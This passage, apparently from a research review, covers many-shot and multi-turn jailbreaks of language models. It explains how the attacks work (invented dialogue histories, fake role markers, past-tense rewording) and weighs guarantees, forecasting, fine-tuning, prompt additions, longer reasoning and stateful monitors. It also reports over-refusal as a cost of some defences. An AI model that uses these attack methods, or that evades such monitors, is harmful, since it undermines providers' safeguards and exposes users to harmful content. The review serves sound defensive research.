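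Long histories could make ε very large. Suppose that, after training, a model gives an unsafe token a probability of 0.01% when it reads a request alone and 50% when the same request follows hundreds of harmful examples, a 5,000-fold difference. Because the formula counts ε twice, the bound would show a benefit only if training cut the unsafe probability on the request alone by a factor of more than 25 million. That is impossible here, because even a drop from 100% to 0.01% is only a factor of 10,000. A version with separate allowances for the old and new models could be less demanding.

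Li, Li and colleagues also used the analysis to design a training method, and tested it on conversations where the model wrote its own answers. Using 400 single-request examples, the method lowered the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 27%. So training on single requests can carry over to conversations of this kind. But the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests also rose, from 5% to 17%.

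### Does independence return for whole conversations?

Developers can also treat a whole conversation as one random draw from a distribution. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, link similar questions in a network and generate conversations by moving from one question to a linked one. In one version, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answers and further from it if the model refuses. They run many conversations, count those with a catastrophic answer, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. For the worst model, the lower end of the interval reached 70%.

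The turns within each of these conversations depend on one another, but the conversations are independent draws from a distribution that the researchers chose. A high lower limit is strong evidence of danger because it shows that many conversations of this kind succeed. A low upper limit would be less reassuring, since a real attacker doesn't have to stick to that distribution.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) needs a slightly weaker assumption. Its guard scores the conversation after each turn and stops it when the score falls to a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer collects *n* conversations with attackers and marks the first unsafe answer in each. The guard must stop at least (*n* + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share of future attacks that the developer wants to block. With 60 recorded attacks and γ = 90%, it must stop at least 55.

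Suppose the new attack and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the conversations would not change their joint probability. Then the new attack is equally likely to hold any rank among the 61, from easiest to hardest to stop, so the guard will stop it in time with probability at least 90%. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, but conversations can also be exchangeable without being independent.

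The guarantee therefore still assumes something close to a fixed distribution, though not strict independence. That assumption is realistic if, as Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem suggest, a developer hires attackers at random from a pool and later attackers come from the same pool. It fails when someone invents a new attack method. When the researchers set the threshold with some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held "in most but not all cases".

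This approach sets the threshold using only attacks, so harmless conversations can't hide a weakness the way they can when a developer averages over ordinary use. But averaging over all attacks can still hide a weakness to one kind. If many-shot jailbreaks make up 5% of the attacks, a guard that blocks 95% overall could miss every many-shot jailbreak.

The guarantee also holds for any number of recorded attacks, but with too few, the guard can be useless. With 15 attacks and γ = 95%, it would have to stop 15.2 of the 15, which is impossible, so the method sets a threshold that ends every conversation immediately. Avoiding this with a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 recorded attacks. Even with enough data, the guard's usefulness depends on the quality of its score. When the threshold was set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, 4% of machine-generated attacks on GPT-5 and 20% of human-written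 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded.

### Forecasting a failure before it happens

Other researchers try to predict when a conversation will fail, without giving a guarantee. They often use a survival curve, which shows the share of conversations with no failure up to each turn. This measures *k*-turn safety for a particular set of users. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) used survival models to predict when a model's answers would become inconsistent. Conversations that had drifted furthest typically lasted about four rounds, compared with usually about eight or more for those that had drifted least. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applied survival analysis to safety in models that read both images and text.

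Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, trained a system to estimate, after each turn, the chance that the first unsafe answer will come one, two or three turns later. It warned of 88% of failures in advance, on average 2.4 turns ahead. In one example, two conversations began with the same four turns about preventing car theft. The system rated both as low risk until the fifth turn, when one user began to combine the earlier answers into a list of weaknesses. The unsafe answer came at turn six.

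The false alarm rate was 12%. At that rate, if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the system would raise about 140 false alarms for every correct warning. The rate might be lower in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately included harmless conversations that resembled attacks. The warnings also prevented fewer attacks than one would expect from the 88% figure. When the system could stop live conversations, the average attack success rate fell from 72% to 46%.

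The forecasting system warned of 79% of failures in conversations of up to three turns and 93% in those of eight or more, but false alarms also rose from 5% to 19%.

### One request with a long invented history

None of these methods yet provides a useful certificate for the original many-shot attack. A request that contains 256 invented exchanges is a single turn, so limits on how safety declines over many turns don't help. Forecasting doesn't help either, because there are no earlier turns to predict the failure from.

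Liu and colleagues' framework only allows the attacker to make small edits to a reference message, which excludes a request filled with invented exchanges. Treating each exchange as a separate turn doesn't solve this, because the definition assumes that the model wrote the answers. A developer could treat the invented history as the starting state. The guarantee doesn't apply if that state counts as unsafe, and if it counts as safe, *p* has to account for it. Claude 2.0 complied with 73% of requests for deceptive content after 205 examples, so *p* could be at most 27%, and the guarantee for five turns would be at most about 0.1%.

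With one turn, the sum in *TRACE* is the chance that the model answers this request harmfully, which is what the developer wanted to know. The bound based on training examples could give that chance only if the model behaved similarly with and without the history.

Conf-Guard comes closest, because it can refuse at the first turn and its theorem doesn't limit the length of a message. A developer could record a few hundred many-shot attacks of various lengths and set a separate threshold for them. The guarantee would then cover future attacks of the same kind, but not longer histories or a new style of example. A proof that covered those would have to bound how much each added example can raise the chance of a harmful answer, up to the full context window. The power law describes that increase for the models and lengths researchers have measured, but it doesn't bound the increase for other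 models or lengths.

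## Defences, and what they cost in helpfulness

No one has yet proved that a defence works against a request containing hundreds of invented exchanges, so developers rely on defences they can only test. They can retrain the model, add text to what it reads, let it reason longer before answering, or run a separate monitor over the conversation. Any of these could make the model refuse harmless requests, learn less from examples, handle long documents worse or respond more slowly. Few studies measure all of these effects.

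### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual safety training would be enough to stop many-shot attacks. They measured the attacks at several points during supervised learning, in which the model imitates good answers, and during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. Harmful answers started out less likely, but they still became more likely at the same rate as examples were added to the prompt. Reinforcement learning can also make all of a model's probabilities sharper or flatter, which might have raised the intercept by itself. The team tested this by adjusting the probabilities directly and found that the effect could explain only a small part of the rise.

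The researchers then trained the model on the attack itself, using prompts with 1 to 10 examples and a final answer that was always harmless. The prompts covered every combination of harmful and harmless example questions, example answers and final requests. After training on about a billion tokens, they tested the model with up to 30 examples and found that the intercept had risen again but the exponent had hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to 10 examples gave the same result on a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Neither method noticeably raised the floor, *K*. A higher floor would have capped the attack's success at any length.

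A higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But Anil and colleagues also found that combining the attack with other jailbreak methods lowers the intercept again, so they doubted that this kind of training would work in the long term.

In April 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery reported a different result for Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations, number-sequence puzzles and attacks with 8 to 65 shots. Half of the attacks used genuine role markers for the fabricated turns. The rest used invented markers, as if the provider had already removed the genuine ones from the user's input. Each attack ended with a proper answer that broke the pattern.

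Before fine-tuning, the logarithm of the harmful answer's negative log-likelihood on the insult test fell by 0.013 with each doubling of the number of examples. After fine-tuning it rose by 0.001, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. When the genuine markers were also removed, it rose by 0.005. It also stayed level or rose on two sets of harmful requests from sources outside the training data. Oddly, it still fell by 0.011 per doubling on the set most like the training data.

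The answers that the models wrote show the same improvement. This table gives the share that two judge models, on average, considered inappropriate after 48 examples (28 for the third set):

| Test set | No defence | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
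| Harmful requests, third source | 22% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Insults | 97% | 64% | 2% | 2% |

Removing the markers was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that removing them worked partly because Llama-3.1-8B is too weak to recognise that invented markers indicate turns in a conversation. The results for Claude 2.0 suggest that a stronger model might get less protection.

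### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their flatter slope to the invented markers in their training data. Without them, they report, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The number of examples may matter as much:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Examples in training prompts | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
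| Most examples in tests | 30 | 48 |
| Effect on exponent | Little or none | Much smaller, often zero |

Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths covered in training, while Anil and colleagues tested up to three times the length of their longest training prompts. A model that had learned to resist patterns only at the lengths seen in training would pass the first test and fail the second, so the two results may be compatible. Neither shows what happens after several hundred examples when training stopped at 65.

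Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful answers begin to appear when the NLL per token drops to about 1.0. On the one set where the fine-tuned model's NLL still fell with more examples, they projected that it would reach that level after about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Both the threshold and the projection are rough. Their published slope and intercept put the crossing nearer 550 examples, and the untuned model with its markers removed was still 99% safe at an NLL slightly below 1.0.

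They describe 32,000 tokens as four times the length of the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so researchers could test the projection directly.

### What the fine-tuned model lost

Over-refusal fell in this case, although training a model to refuse at the end of long prompts might be expected to increase it. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the original and fine-tuned models 200 harmless requests that look harmful, and the fine-tuned model refused significantly fewer of them. It also refused at least as many of 200 harmful requests as the original did.

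The two versions also performed almost identically at in-context learning with up to 64 examples, at least on the task with rows of ones and zeros. The score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of 10, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance.

The loss appeared in long, harmless conversations. Judges who compared the two versions' answers side by side preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%. They found nothing inappropriate in either. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and used fewer lists, so the loss seems to be one of style. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied harmless conversations in the training data would reduce it. Still, this is the loss that most users would notice, because nearly all their conversations are harmless.

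Another version of the training also taught the model to predict the fabricated assistant's harmful answers, so that it would learn to tell that assistant from itself. This version flattened the slope further, and the usual tests showed no ill effects, but Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned it because the model might have been learning to behave badly.

### Adding text to the prompt

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add text to each prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this on prompts that contained 205 examples followed by a request for deceptive content. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the attack success rate from 61% to only 54%. Adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

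The refusals may have had even less effect than it seems. In the main experiment, the undefended rate for the same topic and number of examples was 73%, which differs from the undefended rate in the defence test by more than the seven-point drop the refusals produced. The warnings clearly worked, but Anil and colleagues didn't measure whether they made the model less helpful. A warning attached to every prompt could make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests too.

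Later experiments suggest that the refusals were in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues attribute many-shot jailbreaking to a gradual drift in the model's activations, and they based a defence called SafeEnd on that explanation. It adds one fixed example, a harmful question with a short refusal, after the user's request. Many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B using HarmBench requests succeeded 64% of the time with no defence, 58% with the example at the start of the context, 43% with it in the middle and 4% with it at the end. Another defence, which inserts ten refusals, left the rate at 55%. The position of the refusals evidently matters much more than their number, so the warning at the end may have produced most of the benefit in the earlier test.

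SafeEnd also lowered the success rate from 40% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from about 10% to 4% or 5% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test with 32 to 256 examples on four models, the rate never exceeded about 4%. The paper labels its main results as 32-shot, but elsewhere gives the same undefended rates for Llama at 64 shots and for Qwen at 256. This inconsistency makes comparisons between models unreliable, though it can hardly explain a drop from 64% to 4%.

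Chen and colleagues measured costs more fully than most. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with attack success from the many-shot test on HarmBench:

| Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal on XSTest | Score on long documents (LongBench v2) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 9% | 27.0 | None |
| Training on multi-turn attacks (MUSE) | 25% | 28% | 25.4 | None |
| Blocking text the model finds improbable | 57% | Not tested | 26.6 | 0.9 seconds |
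| Writing and ranking five answers | 52% | Not tested | 26.0 | 7.5 seconds |
| Ten refusal examples | 55% | Not tested | 26.5 | 0.3 seconds |
| One refusal example at the end (SafeEnd) | 4% | 9% | 26.8 | 0.05 seconds |

SafeEnd's other effects on helpfulness were similarly small. On all four models in the main test, scores on two sets of long-document tasks fell by less than one point. The largest relative change was that Qwen's over-refusal rate on a set of everyday questions doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%.

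SafeEnd reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to zero on all four models, including one attack that had worked every time on GPT-4o. Results this good call for some caution. Because the example comes at the end, the last question in the context is no longer the user's, so the model might sometimes continue from the example's refusal instead of responding to the user's request. A judge looking for harmful content would count that as safe. The scores on ordinary tasks suggest that this isn't common, but only reading the answers would show whether it explains the zero success rates.

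The example is also the same for every request, so an attacker could learn it and adapt. Chen and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. They note that the added text may interfere with an application's own instructions or formatting.

### Reasoning for longer

A developer can give a model more computation to reason before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes attacks less effective against two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with no special training against the attacks.

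Their clearest many-shot results come from mathematics. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker filled that space with solved problems that all had the same answer, such as 42. Adding examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In one case, the model's reasoning identified the pattern and included 42 as a possible answer, then returned to the instruction to ignore the tagged text and reached the correct answer, 3,498.

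Reasoning can apparently help a model apply a rule that the examples would otherwise outweigh, but here the rule was explicit and the correct answer was certain. Many-shot attacks requesting harmful information succeeded less than 5% of the time. Rewording the requests in the past tense raised the success rate to as much as 25%, and extra reasoning gave no clear protection. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear cases. More reasoning can't settle a question that the safety policy leaves open. In one case, the judge marked as harmful an account of how people had plagiarised academic work, although nothing in the answer was illegal.

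In the same study, 40 people tried to get prohibited content from o1-preview at five levels of computation for reasoning. Extra reasoning made the attacks harder but didn't stop them. The testers needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 23 at the highest, with little difference among the middle three.

Longer reasoning does not always help, either. At most levels of computation, attacks succeeded more often when the model had reasoned for an unusually long time. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. This pattern is consistent with the weakening refusal signal in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*. An attacker can also try to make the model reason less, though a monitor could notice unusually short reasoning.

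Extra reasoning takes more computation, time and money. Unlike most defences, it usually improves a model's performance on ordinary tasks. However, the experiments did not measure over-refusal, and a model that thinks for longer about a harmless request has more chances to find a reason to refuse it.

The o1 models date from 2024, so this study is best read as an early result. The indirect evidence from GPT-OSS-20B, a later OpenAI reasoning model, is mixed. The model largely resisted Dai and Patel's examples of compliance but not Salmani and Lewis's persistent user. Neither study varied the amount of reasoning, so neither shows how much reasoning helped.

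### Keeping a running score

A monitor leaves the model as it is and looks for signs of danger in the conversation. Classifiers that read a whole history at once tend to miss harm as the text gets longer. The alternative is to keep a score and update it after every turn, as in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a framework from July 2026. In its simplest form, the score after turn *t* is

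$$
\text{score}_t = 0.35\,D_t + 0.45\,I_t + 0.20\,R_t ,
$$

where each quantity lies between 0 and 1. *D* is the distance in meaning between the conversation so far and the user's original aim. *I* measures the sensitive information that the model has revealed about people, organisations and places. It rises faster as a profile nears completion, because the formula squares the share revealed, so half a profile counts as 0.25 and 90% as 0.81 before the weighting for sensitivity. *R* rises when refusals become rarer over the last six turns. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider can ask what the user is trying to do, switch to a stricter model or end the conversation.

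The researchers tested the score on artificial eight-turn conversations, half of them harmful. Each type of harmful conversation had harmless counterparts of the same length on similar topics. The weighted sum did little better than guessing. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it flagged 67% of the harmless ones. One reason was that harmless conversations about historical figures such as Marie Curie mentioned more names and places than harmful conversations about invented people. The measure of refusals was also crude, relying on a list of keywords that agreed with a safety classifier on only 11.5% of the 200 turns checked.

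A small neural network that learned to combine the signals did much better, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%. But when the researchers rebuilt the test with more varied wording and retrained the network, the rate rose to 42.5%, which suggests that it had been relying on repeated phrases. A version trained to disregard differences between types of attack lowered the rate to 17.5%, but it still did poorly on types of attack missing from its training data. Given a random harmful conversation and a random harmless one, it scored the harmful one higher only 65% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. It did worse than guessing on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces.

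The results on conversations written by people are more encouraging. In a test with 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, the improved version could catch 90% of the attacks while flagging 15% of the chats, but only if the developer set the threshold using human conversations. With a threshold set on the artificial data, the basic network caught only 21% of the attacks.

A provider could easily set the threshold slightly too low and interrupt almost all users. In one test of the improved version, a threshold of 0.476 flagged every ordinary chat in the sample, while 0.492 flagged none. The researchers chose 0.492 using those same chats, so it might still cause false alarms in others.

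Delay also grows with the length of the conversation. On an ordinary processor, computing the three signals took 0.07 seconds per turn in a conversation of 8 turns, 0.4 seconds at 32 turns and 1.7 seconds at 128, because the system reprocessed the whole conversation each time. The monitor can run in the background without delaying the answer, but then a harmful answer may reach the user before the warning does.

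On conversations this short, a running score did worse than GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model that read the full text at once and separated the harmful conversations from the harmless ones perfectly. A running score should be most useful when a conversation is too long to read at once, but the framework's tests included no conversations that long. They also included no many-shot attacks, which arrive in a single message, so a provider would still need a filter that examines the content of individual messages.

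### Shorter contexts and weaker in-context learning

More direct solutions would be to limit context length or to make models learn less from examples. Keeping an attacker to eight examples, which Claude 2.0 could withstand, would require a limit of about 2,400 tokens, or 1,800 words. That is smaller than a typical context window at the start of 2023 and about a quarter of one percent of a million-token window. Users could no longer work with long reports or large collections of code, and agents would run out of space after a few steps.

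Even this limit would still allow many failures, since Salmani and Lewis's persistent user needed only a few turns and Zhang and colleagues' distorted attacks needed only a handful of examples. A limit therefore makes a model much less useful and prevents only the failures that need a long history.

Weakening in-context learning would make models less helpful to anyone who uses examples to teach them a format, a writing style or an unfamiliar task. Anil and colleagues feared that this loss would be hard to avoid.

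Ackerman and Panickssery tried to help the model tell a user's text from its own by adding vectors to its activations. Small changes didn't stop the attack, and larger ones disrupted ordinary learning from the context as well as the attack. But their fine-tuning stopped nearly all the attacks in their tests and left performance on the ones-and-zeros task intact. The trade-off was therefore a problem with adding vectors, at least at the lengths they tested.

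After Anil and colleagues gave a model targeted supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely. They attribute this to the model having already learned to give such answers, rather than to a loss of in-context learning.

The ones-and-zeros task is also an easy case, because learning it doesn't conflict with anything in safety training. Suppose a playwright gives the model 50 lines spoken by an abusive character and asks for another. A model that has learned not to continue a pattern of insults may write a poor one, and neither the ones-and-zeros task nor a test of general helpfulness is likely to detect the problem.

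### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

One defence can stop more attacks than another and still reduce helpfulness less. On Llama-3.1-8B, MUSE left the many-shot success rate at 25% and tripled over-refusal, while SafeEnd brought the success rate down to 4% and barely changed over-refusal. Most of the over-refusal that MUSE added must therefore come from its method rather than from a fixed trade-off between helpfulness and safety after long histories.

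The training method in *TRACE* made a model refuse more harmless requests, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning made the same model refuse fewer. Training a model to withstand a dangerous history therefore doesn't always make it refuse more harmless requests. The results don't show which method is better, because the two teams trained against different attacks and used different sets of harmless requests.

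It is too early to conclude that a defence can avoid reducing helpfulness. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one small model, and SafeEnd was tested against attackers who didn't know about it. The tests of over-refusal mostly used single requests with no history. Over-refusal is most likely to affect people whose legitimate histories resemble attacks, such as a moderator who has pasted in hundreds of abusive messages or a safety researcher analysing a many-shot prompt. Researchers could measure this effect by giving a defended model histories like these, ending each with a harmless request, and counting how often it refuses.
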